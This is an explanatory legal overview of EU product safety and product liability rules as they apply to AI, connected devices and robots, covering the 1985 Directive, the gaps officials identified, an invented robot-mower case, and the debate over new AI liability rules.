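# Product safety and liability rules for AI, connected devices and robots: the gaps and the proposals to close them

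## How product safety and product liability work

Product safety law is meant to prevent accidents. It sets out what manufacturers must do before and after they sell a product, and public authorities enforce it. Product liability law determines whether the injured person or somebody else bears the cost after an accident. Legislators wrote most of these rules for finished physical goods, such as kettles and cars, which change little after they leave the factory. Artificial intelligence (AI), connected devices and robots are less suited to these rules because they depend on software, their makers can alter them after the sale, and some continue to learn while in use. Around 2018, officials and scholars began to debate whether the existing rules were adequate and what to add to them.

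The European Union has gone furthest in turning that argument into legislation, so its law is the main example here. The EU legislates through regulations, which bind firms directly, and directives, which each member state must write into its own law (a step called transposition).

### Safety rules before and after the sale

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023) on general product safety, which replaced a 2001 directive, is the basic text for consumer goods. Its central rule is that firms may sell only safe products. A product is safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk or only the minimum risk that goes with its use, provided that this minimum is acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection. A kitchen knife can therefore be safe even though it can cut its user.

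Before selling a product, the manufacturer must analyse its risks and draw up a technical file, which the authorities can ask to see for ten years. Anyone judging the product's safety must consider the other devices it will foreseeably connect to and, where the nature of the product calls for it, its protection against hackers and its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities".

A manufacturer's duties continue after the sale. If it has reason to believe a product on the market is dangerous, it must immediately correct the problem (with a recall if necessary), warn consumers and notify the authorities. It must also investigate complaints, and report without undue delay any accident in which the product killed or seriously hurt someone. Connectivity has made some of these duties easier to carry out. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial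 Intelligence* (2020) describes a 2017 recall in which a smartphone maker sent out a software update that cut the phones' battery capacity to zero, so that owners would stop using them.

Many products, including machinery and radio equipment, have their own safety legislation. *Regulation 2023/988/EU*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, describes the general regulation as a "safety net" for risks to do with these products that the sector rules do not cover. The duty to report accidents still applies.

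Much of this sector legislation follows a method that EU governments adopted in 1985. The European Union's *Blue Guide* (2022), the official handbook to its product rules, explains the method. The legislation sets only "essential requirements". Under the Machinery Directive, for instance, a software fault in a machine's control system must not lead to a hazardous situation, but engineers can decide how to achieve this. Standards bodies then work out the technical details in harmonised standards. These are voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows them benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities initially assume its product meets the requirements in question. A manufacturer that chooses another solution must show that it meets the requirements, usually with the help of an independent assessment body. For simple products, the manufacturer can usually check its own production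 and sign a declaration, while riskier or more complex products need closer examination.

National market surveillance authorities enforce these rules. Under the general regulation, they can require a firm to describe the risk, provide what it knows about complaints and accidents, and name whoever supplied the parts or embedded software. They can also act against a dangerous product even if it complies with every relevant standard. They do not compensate people for injuries, though a recall may get the owner a repair or a refund.

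### What liability law adds

Liability law also helps prevent damage, according to the European Commission, because whoever expects to pay for damage has a financial reason to avoid causing it. Economists disagree about which form of liability does this best. This role overlaps with that of safety law, and in practice the two support each other. The Commission notes that a product that breaks mandatory safety rules counts as defective under EU product liability law, whether or not its producer was at fault. The European Union's *Blue Guide* remarks that product liability law makes it easier for authorities to accept a manufacturer's own declaration of conformity, presumably because a firm that signs one carelessly may have to pay for the consequences.

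Under product safety law, an authority can intervene before a product has hurt anyone, whereas a liability claim begins with an injured person, who normally carries the burden of proof and loses if a disputed fact remains unproven. The standard of proof, meaning how convinced the court must be, varies from country to country. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, whose independent experts were appointed by the Commission, puts the common-law standard at a probability above 50 per cent. Most continental systems traditionally require near certainty, or at least a high degree of probability. A claim can therefore fail because one necessary fact is unproven, however strong the rest of it is, so it matters a great deal what exactly the claimant has to prove.

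### Three routes to compensation

An injured person can have three main kinds of claim, apart from contract claims, which a bystander seldom has. In the European Commission's example of a car accident, the victim typically has a claim against the car's owner, another against the driver, and a third against the producer if the car had a defect. Each claim has its own legal basis and conditions.

The claim against the driver rests on fault. Under fault-based liability, which English and American lawyers know chiefly as negligence, a person pays only for failing to take the care that the law required. The claimant must prove the damage, the fault, and that the fault caused the damage. To prove fault, the Expert Group explains, the claimant must establish what care the defendant owed and then that the defendant did not take it. Sometimes a statute sets the required care in advance, as a speed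 limit does for drivers. Often no statute does, and the court has to decide afterwards what a prudent person would have done in the circumstances. Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary and Slovakia presume fault as a general rule, so the defendant must disprove it. The great strength of fault-based liability is that it can apply to anyone whose carelessness did harm, including a manufacturer or a mechanic who botched a repair.

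Under strict liability for a dangerous activity, an owner may have to pay for an accident even if they were asleep at home when it happened. From the 19th century onwards, legislators imposed this liability for things they wanted to permit even though some accidents were inevitable, such as railways, motor vehicles, power lines and nuclear plants. The claimant has to show only that there was damage and that the risk in question materialised, not that someone made a mistake or that a mistake caused the injury. Under many motor vehicle statutes, the risk has materialised if the car was "in operation" or played some part in the accident. In return, legislators often cap the amount payable, and they often make insurance compulsory.

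This second route is available only where legislation provides for it, and the rules vary widely across European countries. Croatia and Estonia have general rules for dangerous activities, while other countries list particular ones. Even for road traffic, Malta relies on fault, whereas Germany holds the keeper of a vehicle strictly liable and deliberately kept that rule unchanged when it adapted its road traffic law to automated vehicles.

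To succeed against the producer, the claimant must prove that the car was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. If the brakes failed because of a faulty part, the claimant does not have to show that any engineer or inspector made a mistake.

In practice, the victim of a road accident rarely has to choose among the three. EU law requires insurance for the use of motor vehicles, and victims usually turn first to the insurer, which pays them and can then reclaim the money from the manufacturer if a defect was to blame. As the Expert Group observes, product liability in traffic cases therefore tends to arise only when the insurer seeks reimbursement. Most other technologies have no one who is strictly liable in the way a car owner is, and EU product liability law does not require producers to carry insurance. Someone injured by a household device will generally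 have to show either fault or a defect.

### The bargain of the 1985 Directive

The rules on defects go back to the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) (the 1985 Directive), the first EU-wide law to make producers liable without fault. Its preamble calls such liability the "sole means of adequately solving the problem" of sharing the risks of modern technological production fairly, but adds that fairness also requires letting producers escape liability in certain circumstances. Injured people therefore no longer have to show that the producer did anything wrong, but they must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, and the producer has a fixed list of defences.

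A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the producer presented the product, what use could reasonably be expected, and when the producer put it into circulation, which is roughly when it entered the distribution chain. A product is not defective just because a better model came out later. A product that works badly but safely, such as a vacuum cleaner that hardly cleans, is not defective either.

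"Producer" covers the maker of the finished product, the maker of a faulty component, a company that puts its own brand on the goods, and the business that imports them into the EU. If nobody can identify the producer, a supplier is liable in its place unless it says who supplied the product. If several of them are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one.

A producer avoids liability by proving any one of six things:

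- that it did not put the product into circulation;
- that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation, or arose afterwards (the later-defect defence);
- that it neither made the product for sale or other commercial distribution, nor made or distributed it in the course of business;
- that the defect results from complying with mandatory rules issued by public authorities;
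- that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect (the development risk defence);
- if it made only a component, that the defect stems from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer.

The fourth defence covers only compliance with mandatory rules. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so on its wording a producer cannot rely on the defence merely for having followed one. The fifth was contentious from the start. The directive allowed member states to leave it out if they thought it reduced consumer protection too much, though most kept it. Both the later-defect defence and the development risk defence depend on the circumstances when the product went into circulation, which officials later found awkward for products that change after that date.

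The 1985 Directive covers death, personal injury and damage to private property, but not damage to the defective product itself. Claims for property damage are subject to a threshold of 500 ECU (the unit of account that preceded the euro). The injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. All rights under the directive end ten years after the producer put the particular item into circulation, unless a case is already under way. The injured person's own carelessness can reduce or rule out compensation, but a third party's contribution to the accident does not reduce what the producer owes. Producers cannot contract out of these rules, and the injured person can still bring claims under national law on other grounds, including fault.

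This liability is called strict, even though the claimant has to prove a defect, because it depends on the condition of the product and not on the conduct of the people who made it. If a brake manufacturer tests its hoses as thoroughly as anyone could ask and one cracked hose still slips through, the manufacturer has not been negligent. It must nevertheless pay for the resulting injury, because the hose is defective and having been careful is not one of the six defences. The car owner's liability goes further, since the owner may have to pay even if the car was in perfect order.

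The producer's liability comes closest to fault in the development risk defence, because the defence depends on what somebody could have known. The test is still the state of scientific and technical knowledge, so a producer cannot avoid liability merely by showing that it was unaware of the danger.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 Directive for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 Directive continues to govern older ones. The new directive explicitly includes software as a product and changes several rules on evidence and on what happens after the sale. Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, though certain presumptions now help them do so, and manufacturers still have a list of defences.

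### An invented case: the robot mower

The European Commission named automatic lawnmowers and surgery robots as AI products that people are entitled to expect to be safe. The following case is invented but ordinary.

A household buys an internet-connected robot mower. The mower uses its sensors to map the garden and keeps revising the map as it works. Some months after the sale, it installs a software update from the manufacturer. A week later it crosses the unfenced boundary into the next garden and cuts the neighbour's foot. The neighbour has no contract with the manufacturer or the shop. Nobody can tell by looking at the mower whether its original design, what it had learned about the garden, or the update caused it to cross the boundary.

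## The gaps officials found between 2018 and 2020

European Commission officials began to study cases like that of the robot mower systematically in 2018. That April, Commission staff drew up an initial outline of the liability problems, using delivery drones, self-driving cars and smart homes as examples. In May, the Commission published its first evaluation of the 1985 Directive, and in 2019 the Expert Group reported on liability law as a whole. The Commission's February 2020 report then covered both safety and liability.

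Officials had little experience to draw on. The European Commission must review the 1985 Directive every five years. For its 2018 review, *Application of the Council Directive on the approximation of the laws*, outside researchers found 798 product liability claims from 2000 to 2016. They could identify only one court case that specifically concerned emerging digital technology, which was about a data storage unit in Bulgaria. Officials concluded that the directive was still "an adequate tool", but that they needed to clarify its main concepts, including "product", "defect" and "damage".

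In the consultation for the European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2018), 26 of the 48 respondents in the consumer group wanted to adapt the directive to products such as connected or self-learning devices. Only 10 of the 40 producers agreed, and nearly half of the producers said they did not know. Most member states wanted robust evidence of shortcomings before anyone changed the law.

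The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies listed seven features of the new technologies that strain liability law: complexity, opacity, openness to later changes, autonomy, limited predictability, dependence on data, and vulnerability to attack. The group thought each might be only a gradual change, but that their combined effect was disruptive. The Commission listed much the same features in 2020 but gave more attention to software updates and long supply chains.

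People in this debate used "gap" for several different problems. Sometimes no rule applied. More often a rule applied, but nobody knew how a court or an authority would interpret it, which is better described as an uncertainty. In other cases the victim had a clear right that would cost too much to enforce, a practical obstacle that clearer wording does not remove.

### Connected products

Weak security or a lost connection can make a product dangerous even if nothing in it burns, cuts or breaks. The European Commission took two examples from the EU's rapid alert system, through which national authorities warn one another about dangerous goods. Iceland had reported a smartwatch meant partly to keep children safe. The watch itself would not hurt a child, but its security was so weak that a stranger could use it to track or contact the child wearing it. Germany had reported a passenger car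 whose radio might have a security hole that would let an outsider reach the car's control systems and cause an accident. A connected fire alarm that goes offline might not alert anyone to a fire.

EU product safety law generally set no specific, mandatory requirements for manufacturers to design products against cyber-threats of this kind. The rules for medical devices, measuring instruments, radio equipment and vehicles had some security provisions, but the EU's cybersecurity certification scheme was voluntary. The Commission still argued that the legal concept of safety already covered every kind of risk arising from a product, including hacking and lost connections, and that explicit provisions would make this clearer. The two alerts support that reading, because the Icelandic and German authorities reported the products without waiting for new legislation.

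Liability law was similarly uncertain. Whether a product is defective under the 1985 Directive depends on what people are entitled to expect, and the Commission conceded that this was "not entirely clear" for security. If someone hacked the car radio and caused a crash, the victim would have to persuade a court that the security hole was a defect. If the court agreed, the hacker's part in the crash would not reduce what the manufacturer owed. The family of a child whom a stranger had tracked through the watch would be worse off, because the directive covers only injury and property damage, and the Commission had concluded in 2018 that an infringement of privacy is neither. This was a true gap in the directive, although EU data protection law offers a separate claim for some losses of this kind.

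### Machines that act and learn on their own

Safety law relies heavily on the manufacturer's risk assessment before sale. This works for an autonomous machine as long as the manufacturer can predict how it will behave. Otherwise, the assessment may no longer describe the product people are using. The European Commission thought existing law might already require a new assessment where a product's own learning changed its intended use and affected its compliance with safety requirements. But it identified no procedure for this in general product law and suggested creating one. Railway law, which offered a model, requires anyone who modifies a vehicle after certification to follow a set procedure, with criteria for deciding whether the authority must be involved.

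The Commission also found that product safety law did not explicitly require human oversight of self-learning products or mention harm to mental health. It thought humanoid robots might cause such harm, for instance to older people in care. The legal definition of a safe product refers to health, which commonly includes mental wellbeing, so closing this gap too mostly meant stating explicitly what the law arguably already covered.

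In a 2020 footnote, the Commission acknowledged that machines mostly learned during training and did not have to keep learning once in use. In healthcare especially, they normally stopped learning after their training had succeeded. The Commission therefore concluded that autonomous behaviour did not, at that stage, mean that products were performing tasks their developers had not foreseen.

Autonomy is difficult for liability law because fault rules were designed for human conduct. A court can ask what a careful driver would have done, but there was no established standard for how a learning system should function. The Expert Group noted that a developer may have used the best available knowledge when launching a system that later causes harm by acting autonomously. The court would then have to decide whether putting such a system on the market was itself careless.

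The Expert Group's example of a surgical robot shows how a victim could have no claim. A hospital and its staff take every possible care, but the robot malfunctions in a way that nobody could have foreseen and that is unrelated to its condition on delivery. Nobody is at fault, and the manufacturer can rely on the later-defect defence because the robot was not defective when it entered circulation. If a human surgeon had made a comparable mistake, the hospital would have had to pay under national rules that make employers liable for their staff. The Expert Group considered it inconsistent to compensate the patient in only one of these cases when the injury is the same in both.

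Product liability did not depend on fault, but it was unclear when a machine's unexpected behaviour counted as a defect. The European Commission wrote in 2018 that manufacturers build robots to act autonomously, so one could argue that not every unforeseen action is a defect. But it also noted that people use robots for particular tasks and expect them to perform those tasks safely.

### Dependence on data

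A well-built machine can still do harm because of the data it relies on. The European Commission gave the example of fruit-picking robots, which have to find ripe fruit on a tree or on the ground. Their algorithms classified fruit correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, but a shortcoming in the datasets could lead a robot to make a poor decision and injure an animal or a person. An object-detection system may also struggle in bad light unless its designers include data from tests in poorly lit places.

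Safety legislation did not explicitly deal with faulty data. The Commission thought manufacturers should still consider the accuracy and relevance of data when designing and testing a product, because they must consider how people will use it. Once again, the law set a general duty without detailing how to fulfil it. The Commission asked whether the law should set specific requirements for data at the design stage, and whether it should require a way to keep data reliable throughout a product's use.

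That second question matters because data can go out of date. In June 2017 an autonomous drone in Britain flew into a crane that builders had put up after the drone's route data were programmed.

The fruit-picking robot is probably the easier case under the 1985 Directive. The manufacturer sold a physical machine, and if poor training data made it unsafe, the machine was defective from the start. The Directive is harder to apply to data that another company supplies later. The Expert Group noted that lawyers disagreed about whether a data feed was a product. It also observed that manufacturers have limited control over a machine that depends on data from third parties or from its surroundings.

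### Complex systems and long supply chains

Safety law handled complexity best. A manufacturer assessing a smart-home device already had to consider the other devices to which it would foreseeably connect, and transport authorities approve whole vehicles as well as their components. Long supply chains caused little difficulty either, because the producer that places the finished product on the market is responsible for all of it, including software from other companies. The European Commission said this rule had "proved adequate" for the supply chains of the time, but suggested explicit duties to cooperate for more complicated ones. Software producers, for instance, would have to pass safety information down the chain. The Lifts Directive already imposed a similar duty by requiring whoever designs and makes a lift to give the installer the documents needed to install and test it safely.

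Complexity is a much bigger problem after an accident. The Expert Group imagined an autonomous car that hits a tree. The hardware or the original software may have been badly designed, or the car may have misread correct data or received incorrect data. An update from the manufacturer or somebody else may have been faulty, or the owner may have failed to install an update that would have prevented the crash. Several of these may be true at once.

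Traditionally, if a victim cannot show which of several possible causes was decisive, some European legal systems hold nobody liable, which leaves the victim with nothing. Most hold all the possible culprits liable for the full amount, which is hard on those who did nothing wrong and encourages victims to sue whoever has the most money. A few newer approaches make each possible culprit pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm.

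Long supply chains also created something close to a true gap. The importer is normally liable for foreign goods, but if a customer downloads software directly from a company outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), there is typically no importer. The Expert Group warned that the victim might then have nobody to sue within the area.

### Software and updates

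Under the safety rules in force in 2020, the manufacturer had to assess the risks of any software in the product at the time of sale. The European Commission compared a later update to maintenance if it did not significantly modify the product or introduce risks missing from the original assessment. An update that changed the product substantially could legally make it a new product, which would have to be checked against the safety rules again.

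Stand-alone software, such as an app that the owner downloads later, was less clearly covered. The legislation for particular kinds of product generally had no specific provisions for it, though there were exceptions, such as the rules for medical devices. According to CMS's *High-risk AI*, a law firm's summary of the White Paper that the Commission published with its 2020 report, general safety legislation applied only to products, so it did not cover AI-based services at all.

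Liability law had a similar problem. The 1985 Directive defines a product as any movable item, and includes electricity. The European Commission explained in 2018 that this definition was taken to cover only tangible goods, because intangible products were not yet widespread when the directive was adopted. Software that steers a machine could count as part of the machine, so the mower's original software posed no great difficulty. Scholars disagreed about whether software obtained separately was a product or something closer to a service.

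Whether software counted as a product or a service could decide whether a victim could claim compensation without proving fault. Nine member states had non-contractual liability rules that specifically protected consumers against defective software or services, and two of these, Greece and Lithuania, had extended the directive's own rules to provide that protection. The other eighteen had no such rules. The Commission found "little evidence of practical problems", partly because most makers of connected devices and robots who answered one of its consultations said they had never had trouble telling whether they were selling a product or a service. Their answers are weak reassurance, since a company that sells devices is unlikely to have that trouble. The text adopted by the European Parliament (2024) settled the question by including software as a product.

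A harder problem was that the directive relied on a single moment, when the producer puts the product into circulation. The Expert Group observed that this ruled out claims over anything the producer added later through an update, and that the directive did not require producers to monitor their products after the sale.

Suppose that the update made the mower misjudge the boundary of the garden. The mower was safe when it left the factory, so the manufacturer could argue that the defect arose afterwards, even though it had written and sent the update itself. The neighbour might reply that the update was itself a defective product, but it was disputed whether software counted as a product. In most countries the neighbour could also sue under general fault rules, which according to the Expert Group might make the manufacturer liable for bad updates or for failing to monitor its products. That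 claim required proof of carelessness, so the gap was in liability without fault.

The European Commission expected producers to make more use of both defences that depend on this moment. A producer might argue that a defect arose later, or invoke the development risk defence, for example by claiming that nobody could have discovered a security weakness at the time of sale. Experience with older products gave this prediction only limited support. In 2018 the Commission had compared member states that allowed the development risk defence with those that did not, and found only marginally more claims per person where producers could not use it.

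The Commission also noted that a court might treat an owner's failure to install a safety update as carelessness and reduce the owner's compensation. The principle was old, but connected products gave courts many more occasions to apply it. It would affect owners more than bystanders. If the mower had cut its owner's foot after the owner had ignored an update, the manufacturer could have asked to pay less, but it could not do so against the neighbour, who had no update to install.

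### Opacity and the cost of proof

Some machine-learning systems are so opaque that even experts cannot easily explain their behaviour. This affects authorities as well as victims. *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief by Gasparotti, Harta and Hoffmann on the Commission's White Paper, summarises the concern that it is difficult to check whether a system complies with the law if nobody can trace how it reached a decision. Safety legislation did not explicitly address this opacity. As one remedy, the European Commission considered making developers disclose a system's design parameters, and information about its datasets, after an accident.

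A victim needs much the same information but has fewer means of getting it. The Expert Group compared two smoke detectors that fail to sound the alarm. One has bad wiring, which an expert can find and may even be able to see. The other has an error in its firmware (the software built into the device), and to prove this an expert has to analyse the code and how well it suits the hardware. If the software has also changed through learning or updates, the expert has to work out which faults were there from the beginning and which appeared later, because that determines whom the victim should sue.

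Victims have to pay for such analysis in advance. They may recover the money if they win, but they cannot easily judge their chances beforehand. The European Commission added that they might be unable to get access to the algorithm and data unless the company they wanted to sue cooperated. It thought some victims might not be able to bring a claim in practice.

Courts had found ways to help victims in older cases. In 2018 the European Commission described how a motorcyclist won compensation after his front brakes seized without warning. He did not have to identify a specific design or manufacturing fault, because other motorcycles of the same type did not have the problem and the court could infer that his brakes were defective. This reasoning may be less useful for software. If every robot mower of a given model has received the same faulty update, comparing one with the rest will show no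 difference. The comparison might work better if the cause was something a single mower had learned in its own garden.

### Why change laws that could cope

The European Commission concluded that existing EU and national liability laws were in principle "able to cope with emerging technologies". The Expert Group had likewise found that national laws ensured at least basic protection. The Commission still proposed to consider changes, because the size and combined effect of the difficulties could leave some victims without compensation they ought to receive.

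The Commission's first concern was that people injured by AI products might be less well protected than people injured by ordinary ones, which it feared would make people hesitate to use the technology. It also worried that companies unable to predict their liability might invest less and would pay more for legal information and insurance, which would hurt small firms most. If each member state tried to solve the problem alone, companies selling across borders would face increasingly varied national rules.

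Apart from the safety alerts, the examples in the 2020 report were largely hypothetical, and member states' call for evidence of real shortcomings remained mostly unanswered. There were few court cases, but that proves little if the cost of proof kept victims out of court. This explanation is plausible, though the technologies were also new and not yet common, which would explain the shortage equally well.

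In 2018 the European Commission mainly intended to issue guidance on applying the 1985 Directive, and to update its concepts only if necessary. By 2020 it was considering amendments to the directive, including to its definition of a product and its concept of putting into circulation. It also asked for views on easing the burden of proof for most AI applications. For a small group with a particular risk profile, such as drones and delivery robots in public spaces, it asked for views on strict liability, possibly with compulsory insurance.

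Each of these measures suits a different kind of problem. Guidance or a clearer definition can settle questions such as whether an app is a product, but it does not help a victim who cannot afford to have the code analysed. Easier proof would help that victim but not the patient injured by the surgical robot, because that case involved no fault or original defect to prove. How much new law was needed therefore depended on which of these problems people expected to be common.

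## The case for safety rules and existing liability law

Opponents of new AI liability rules argue that safety rules keep dangerous machines off the market and that existing tort law (the general law of civil wrongs, including negligence) compensates people who are hurt anyway. They think the problems officials described in 2020 mainly required better safety rules, and that the EU has since written them.

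The position has strong support in the EU institutions. In an October 2026 European Parliament debate, Socialists and Greens called for a new AI liability law. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, its 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

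Parliament's internal market committee had reached a similar view in May 2025. It voted 32 to 15 to reject the proposed AI Liability Directive, a 2022 plan to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The committee considered the proposal premature and unnecessary, and the Commission withdrew it that October, according to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's public record of the proposal. Many of the arguments below come from the debate over that proposal, but several would apply to any liability law written specifically for AI.

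### What the new safety rules require

Four laws matter most. The General Product Safety Regulation covers consumer goods in general. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive. The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers the security of connected products and software. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose.

The Cyber Resilience Act creates a general duty to design products against hackers, which the Commission found missing in 2020. A manufacturer must assess a product's security risks, sell it with secure default settings and without known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit, and protect it against unauthorised access. After the sale, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities and provide free security updates for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. It must also warn the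 authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability.

The Act targets products like the insecure children's smartwatch that Iceland reported. It classes wearable devices for children as "important" products, so a manufacturer that does not follow recognised standards or certification schemes must have an independent body assess the watch. The Act excludes cars, like the one with the vulnerable radio, because vehicle approval rules have their own security requirements. The General Product Safety Regulation covers the fire alarm that goes offline. Under that regulation, anyone assessing a product's safety features should consider a possible loss of connection.

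The Machinery Regulation deals most directly with machines that change their own behaviour. Besides assessing the machine as sold, manufacturers must now also assess later hazards that they can foresee at the time of sale as part of the machine's intended evolution. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Its safety software must record data on its decisions, and these records must remain available for a year. If machine learning performs a safety function, the manufacturer must involve an independent body in certifying the machine. Designers must also prevent psychological stress from interaction with the machine, which partly addresses the Commission's concern about humanoid robots.

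These rules suit the robot mower well, assuming that constantly revising its map counts as self-evolving behaviour. A mower that cuts a neighbour's foot in the next garden has left its movement space, and its manufacturer should have considered that possibility before selling it. An authority could demand a correction or a recall without first working out whether the design, the learning or the update was responsible, though a court hearing the neighbour's claim may well have to decide that.

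The AI Act covers poor data and opacity, but its detailed duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's online guide to the regulation, *AI Act*, gives examples such as AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. Providers, meaning those who develop such systems and put them on the market, must use training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. They must design the systems to log events automatically and to let people oversee and stop them. They must also monitor the systems in use and report serious incidents.

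For systems that continue to learn, the AI Act supplies the procedure that the Commission had found missing from general product law. Changes that the provider plans in advance and includes in the original assessment do not require a new assessment, but other substantial changes do.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lists the risks that these duties address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack, and lack of transparency. These risks overlap considerably with the features that the Expert Group had said strain liability law, so legislators have responded to much of the same problem through safety law.

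The rules for stand-alone software are also clearer. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software sold on its own if it connects to a device or network. The Machinery Regulation treats separately sold software with a safety function as a safety component. To address long supply chains, the AI Act requires most component suppliers to agree in writing to give the provider of a high-risk system the information and technical access it needs. The General Product Safety Regulation allows a product onto the consumer market only if a business established in the EU takes on certain safety tasks, such as keeping documents for the authorities. Authorities then have someone to contact about a product from abroad, though this requirement does not by itself make that business liable to a victim.

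### When the rules apply

Several of these rules are still to come.

| Law | When it applies |
|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Since 13 December 2024 |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027, with further AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
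| AI Act: high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The old Machinery Directive continues to apply to new machines until January 2027. But smartwatches and other internet-connected radio equipment have had to meet separate security requirements since August 2025.

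The amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the two later dates for high-risk AI. According to its preamble, this was because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. Without standards, each provider would have had to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" data or adequate oversight meant, and small firms are least able to do that.

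The omnibus also moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The Commission has to write these requirements into the Regulation in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028, and they must offer a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's.

Two other provisions limit what the rules will achieve. The first narrows the definition of a safety component. Under the European Union's amending regulation, AI performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it only makes a product more convenient or improves its performance. It is not obvious whether the mower's mapping software performs a safety function. It is meant to help the mower cut the lawn efficiently, but a mistake in the map can send the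 blades onto the property next door.

A grace period also allows a company that lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date to keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. Systems designed without the required safeguards could therefore still be on sale well after 2028. The grace period ends if the design changes significantly, which may happen sooner with software than with ordinary hardware.

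### Why existing liability law might be enough

Negligence law does not have separate rules for each invention, so a person who carelessly injures a neighbour has to pay compensation whether the accident involved a scythe or a robot. In the American debate, Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general principles like this are as ready for AI as they were for earlier technologies, and that courts can adapt them case by case. Legislators cannot know how a technology will develop, so rules written for its current form soon become outdated. Such rules may also lock in early designs, and the largest companies are best placed to influence what the rules require. Dickinson does accept some legal change, provided that it is "rare, modest, and general".

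Dickinson's objections apply equally to safety legislation such as the AI Act, so European opponents of AI liability rules can use only half of this argument. The Act's history gives those objections some support. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on the general-purpose models behind chatbots, so legislators had to add one during the negotiations. Two years after publishing the final text, they were already postponing deadlines and rewriting definitions.

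General law has difficulties too, as the dispute over software under the 1985 Directive showed. Legislators settled that dispute with the 2024 Directive, a general reform of product liability rather than a special law for AI. Opponents of such a law count the reform as existing law. Kroet (2025), in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*, reports that Svenja Hahn, a German liberal on the internal market committee, considered product liability and national tort law sufficient. Technology companies said that the revised product liability rules already covered the matter, according to Euronews (2025). Their case was weaker before the reform and remains weaker for products sold under the 1985 Directive.

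The reform leaves out some kinds of damage. Insurance Europe, the federation of European insurers, argued in January 2025 that national tort law usually deals with these, and that nobody had shown they would be central to future AI claims. It said that changing national court procedure to address them would be disproportionate. Insurers have a financial interest in the question, because easier claims would mean more payouts but might also lead more companies to buy insurance.

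Another argument is that courts can already help a victim who lacks evidence. France argued this in most detail in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a collection of member states' comments on the AI Liability Directive proposal. A French judge can order measures to secure evidence before anyone has sued, if the applicant has a legitimate reason. The order can cover a document held by the future opponent or a third party, if the document is essential for establishing the truth and cannot be obtained another way. Once the case has begun, the judge can impose financial penalties on a party that fails to produce evidence. The judge may also presume that a fault caused the damage. The court that inferred a defect in the motorcyclist's brakes was similarly flexible.

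The other comments in the collection show that this flexibility varies a great deal between countries. Belgium has no procedure for taking evidence before a lawsuit. Czechia allows disclosure at that stage only in competition cases, although a court may secure evidence that would be difficult or impossible to obtain later. Danish courts can sometimes take evidence in advance, but Danish law does not help a claimant identify whom to sue, and the claimant must name a defendant before seeking compensation. The argument that courts have the necessary tools is therefore fairly persuasive if the mower's neighbour lives in France, but much less so if the neighbour lives in Belgium.

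Belgium thought that specialised lawyers could usually identify the right defendant, and that a claimant who discovered another possible culprit during the case could add them to it. Denmark and France pointed to the AI Act, which lets people complain to the authorities about a high-risk system and sets up a public database where providers of many such systems must register their contact details.

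Czechia answered that victims there often do not need to prove fault, because Czech law has special liability rules for damage involving transport, objects, the operation of a business and defective products. It warned that special fault rules for AI might draw attention away from these better options. The Czech rules might help a patient in the Expert Group's surgical robot example, where nobody was careless and the robot had no original defect. Someone injured in a country with fewer such rules would have to prove fault or a defect.

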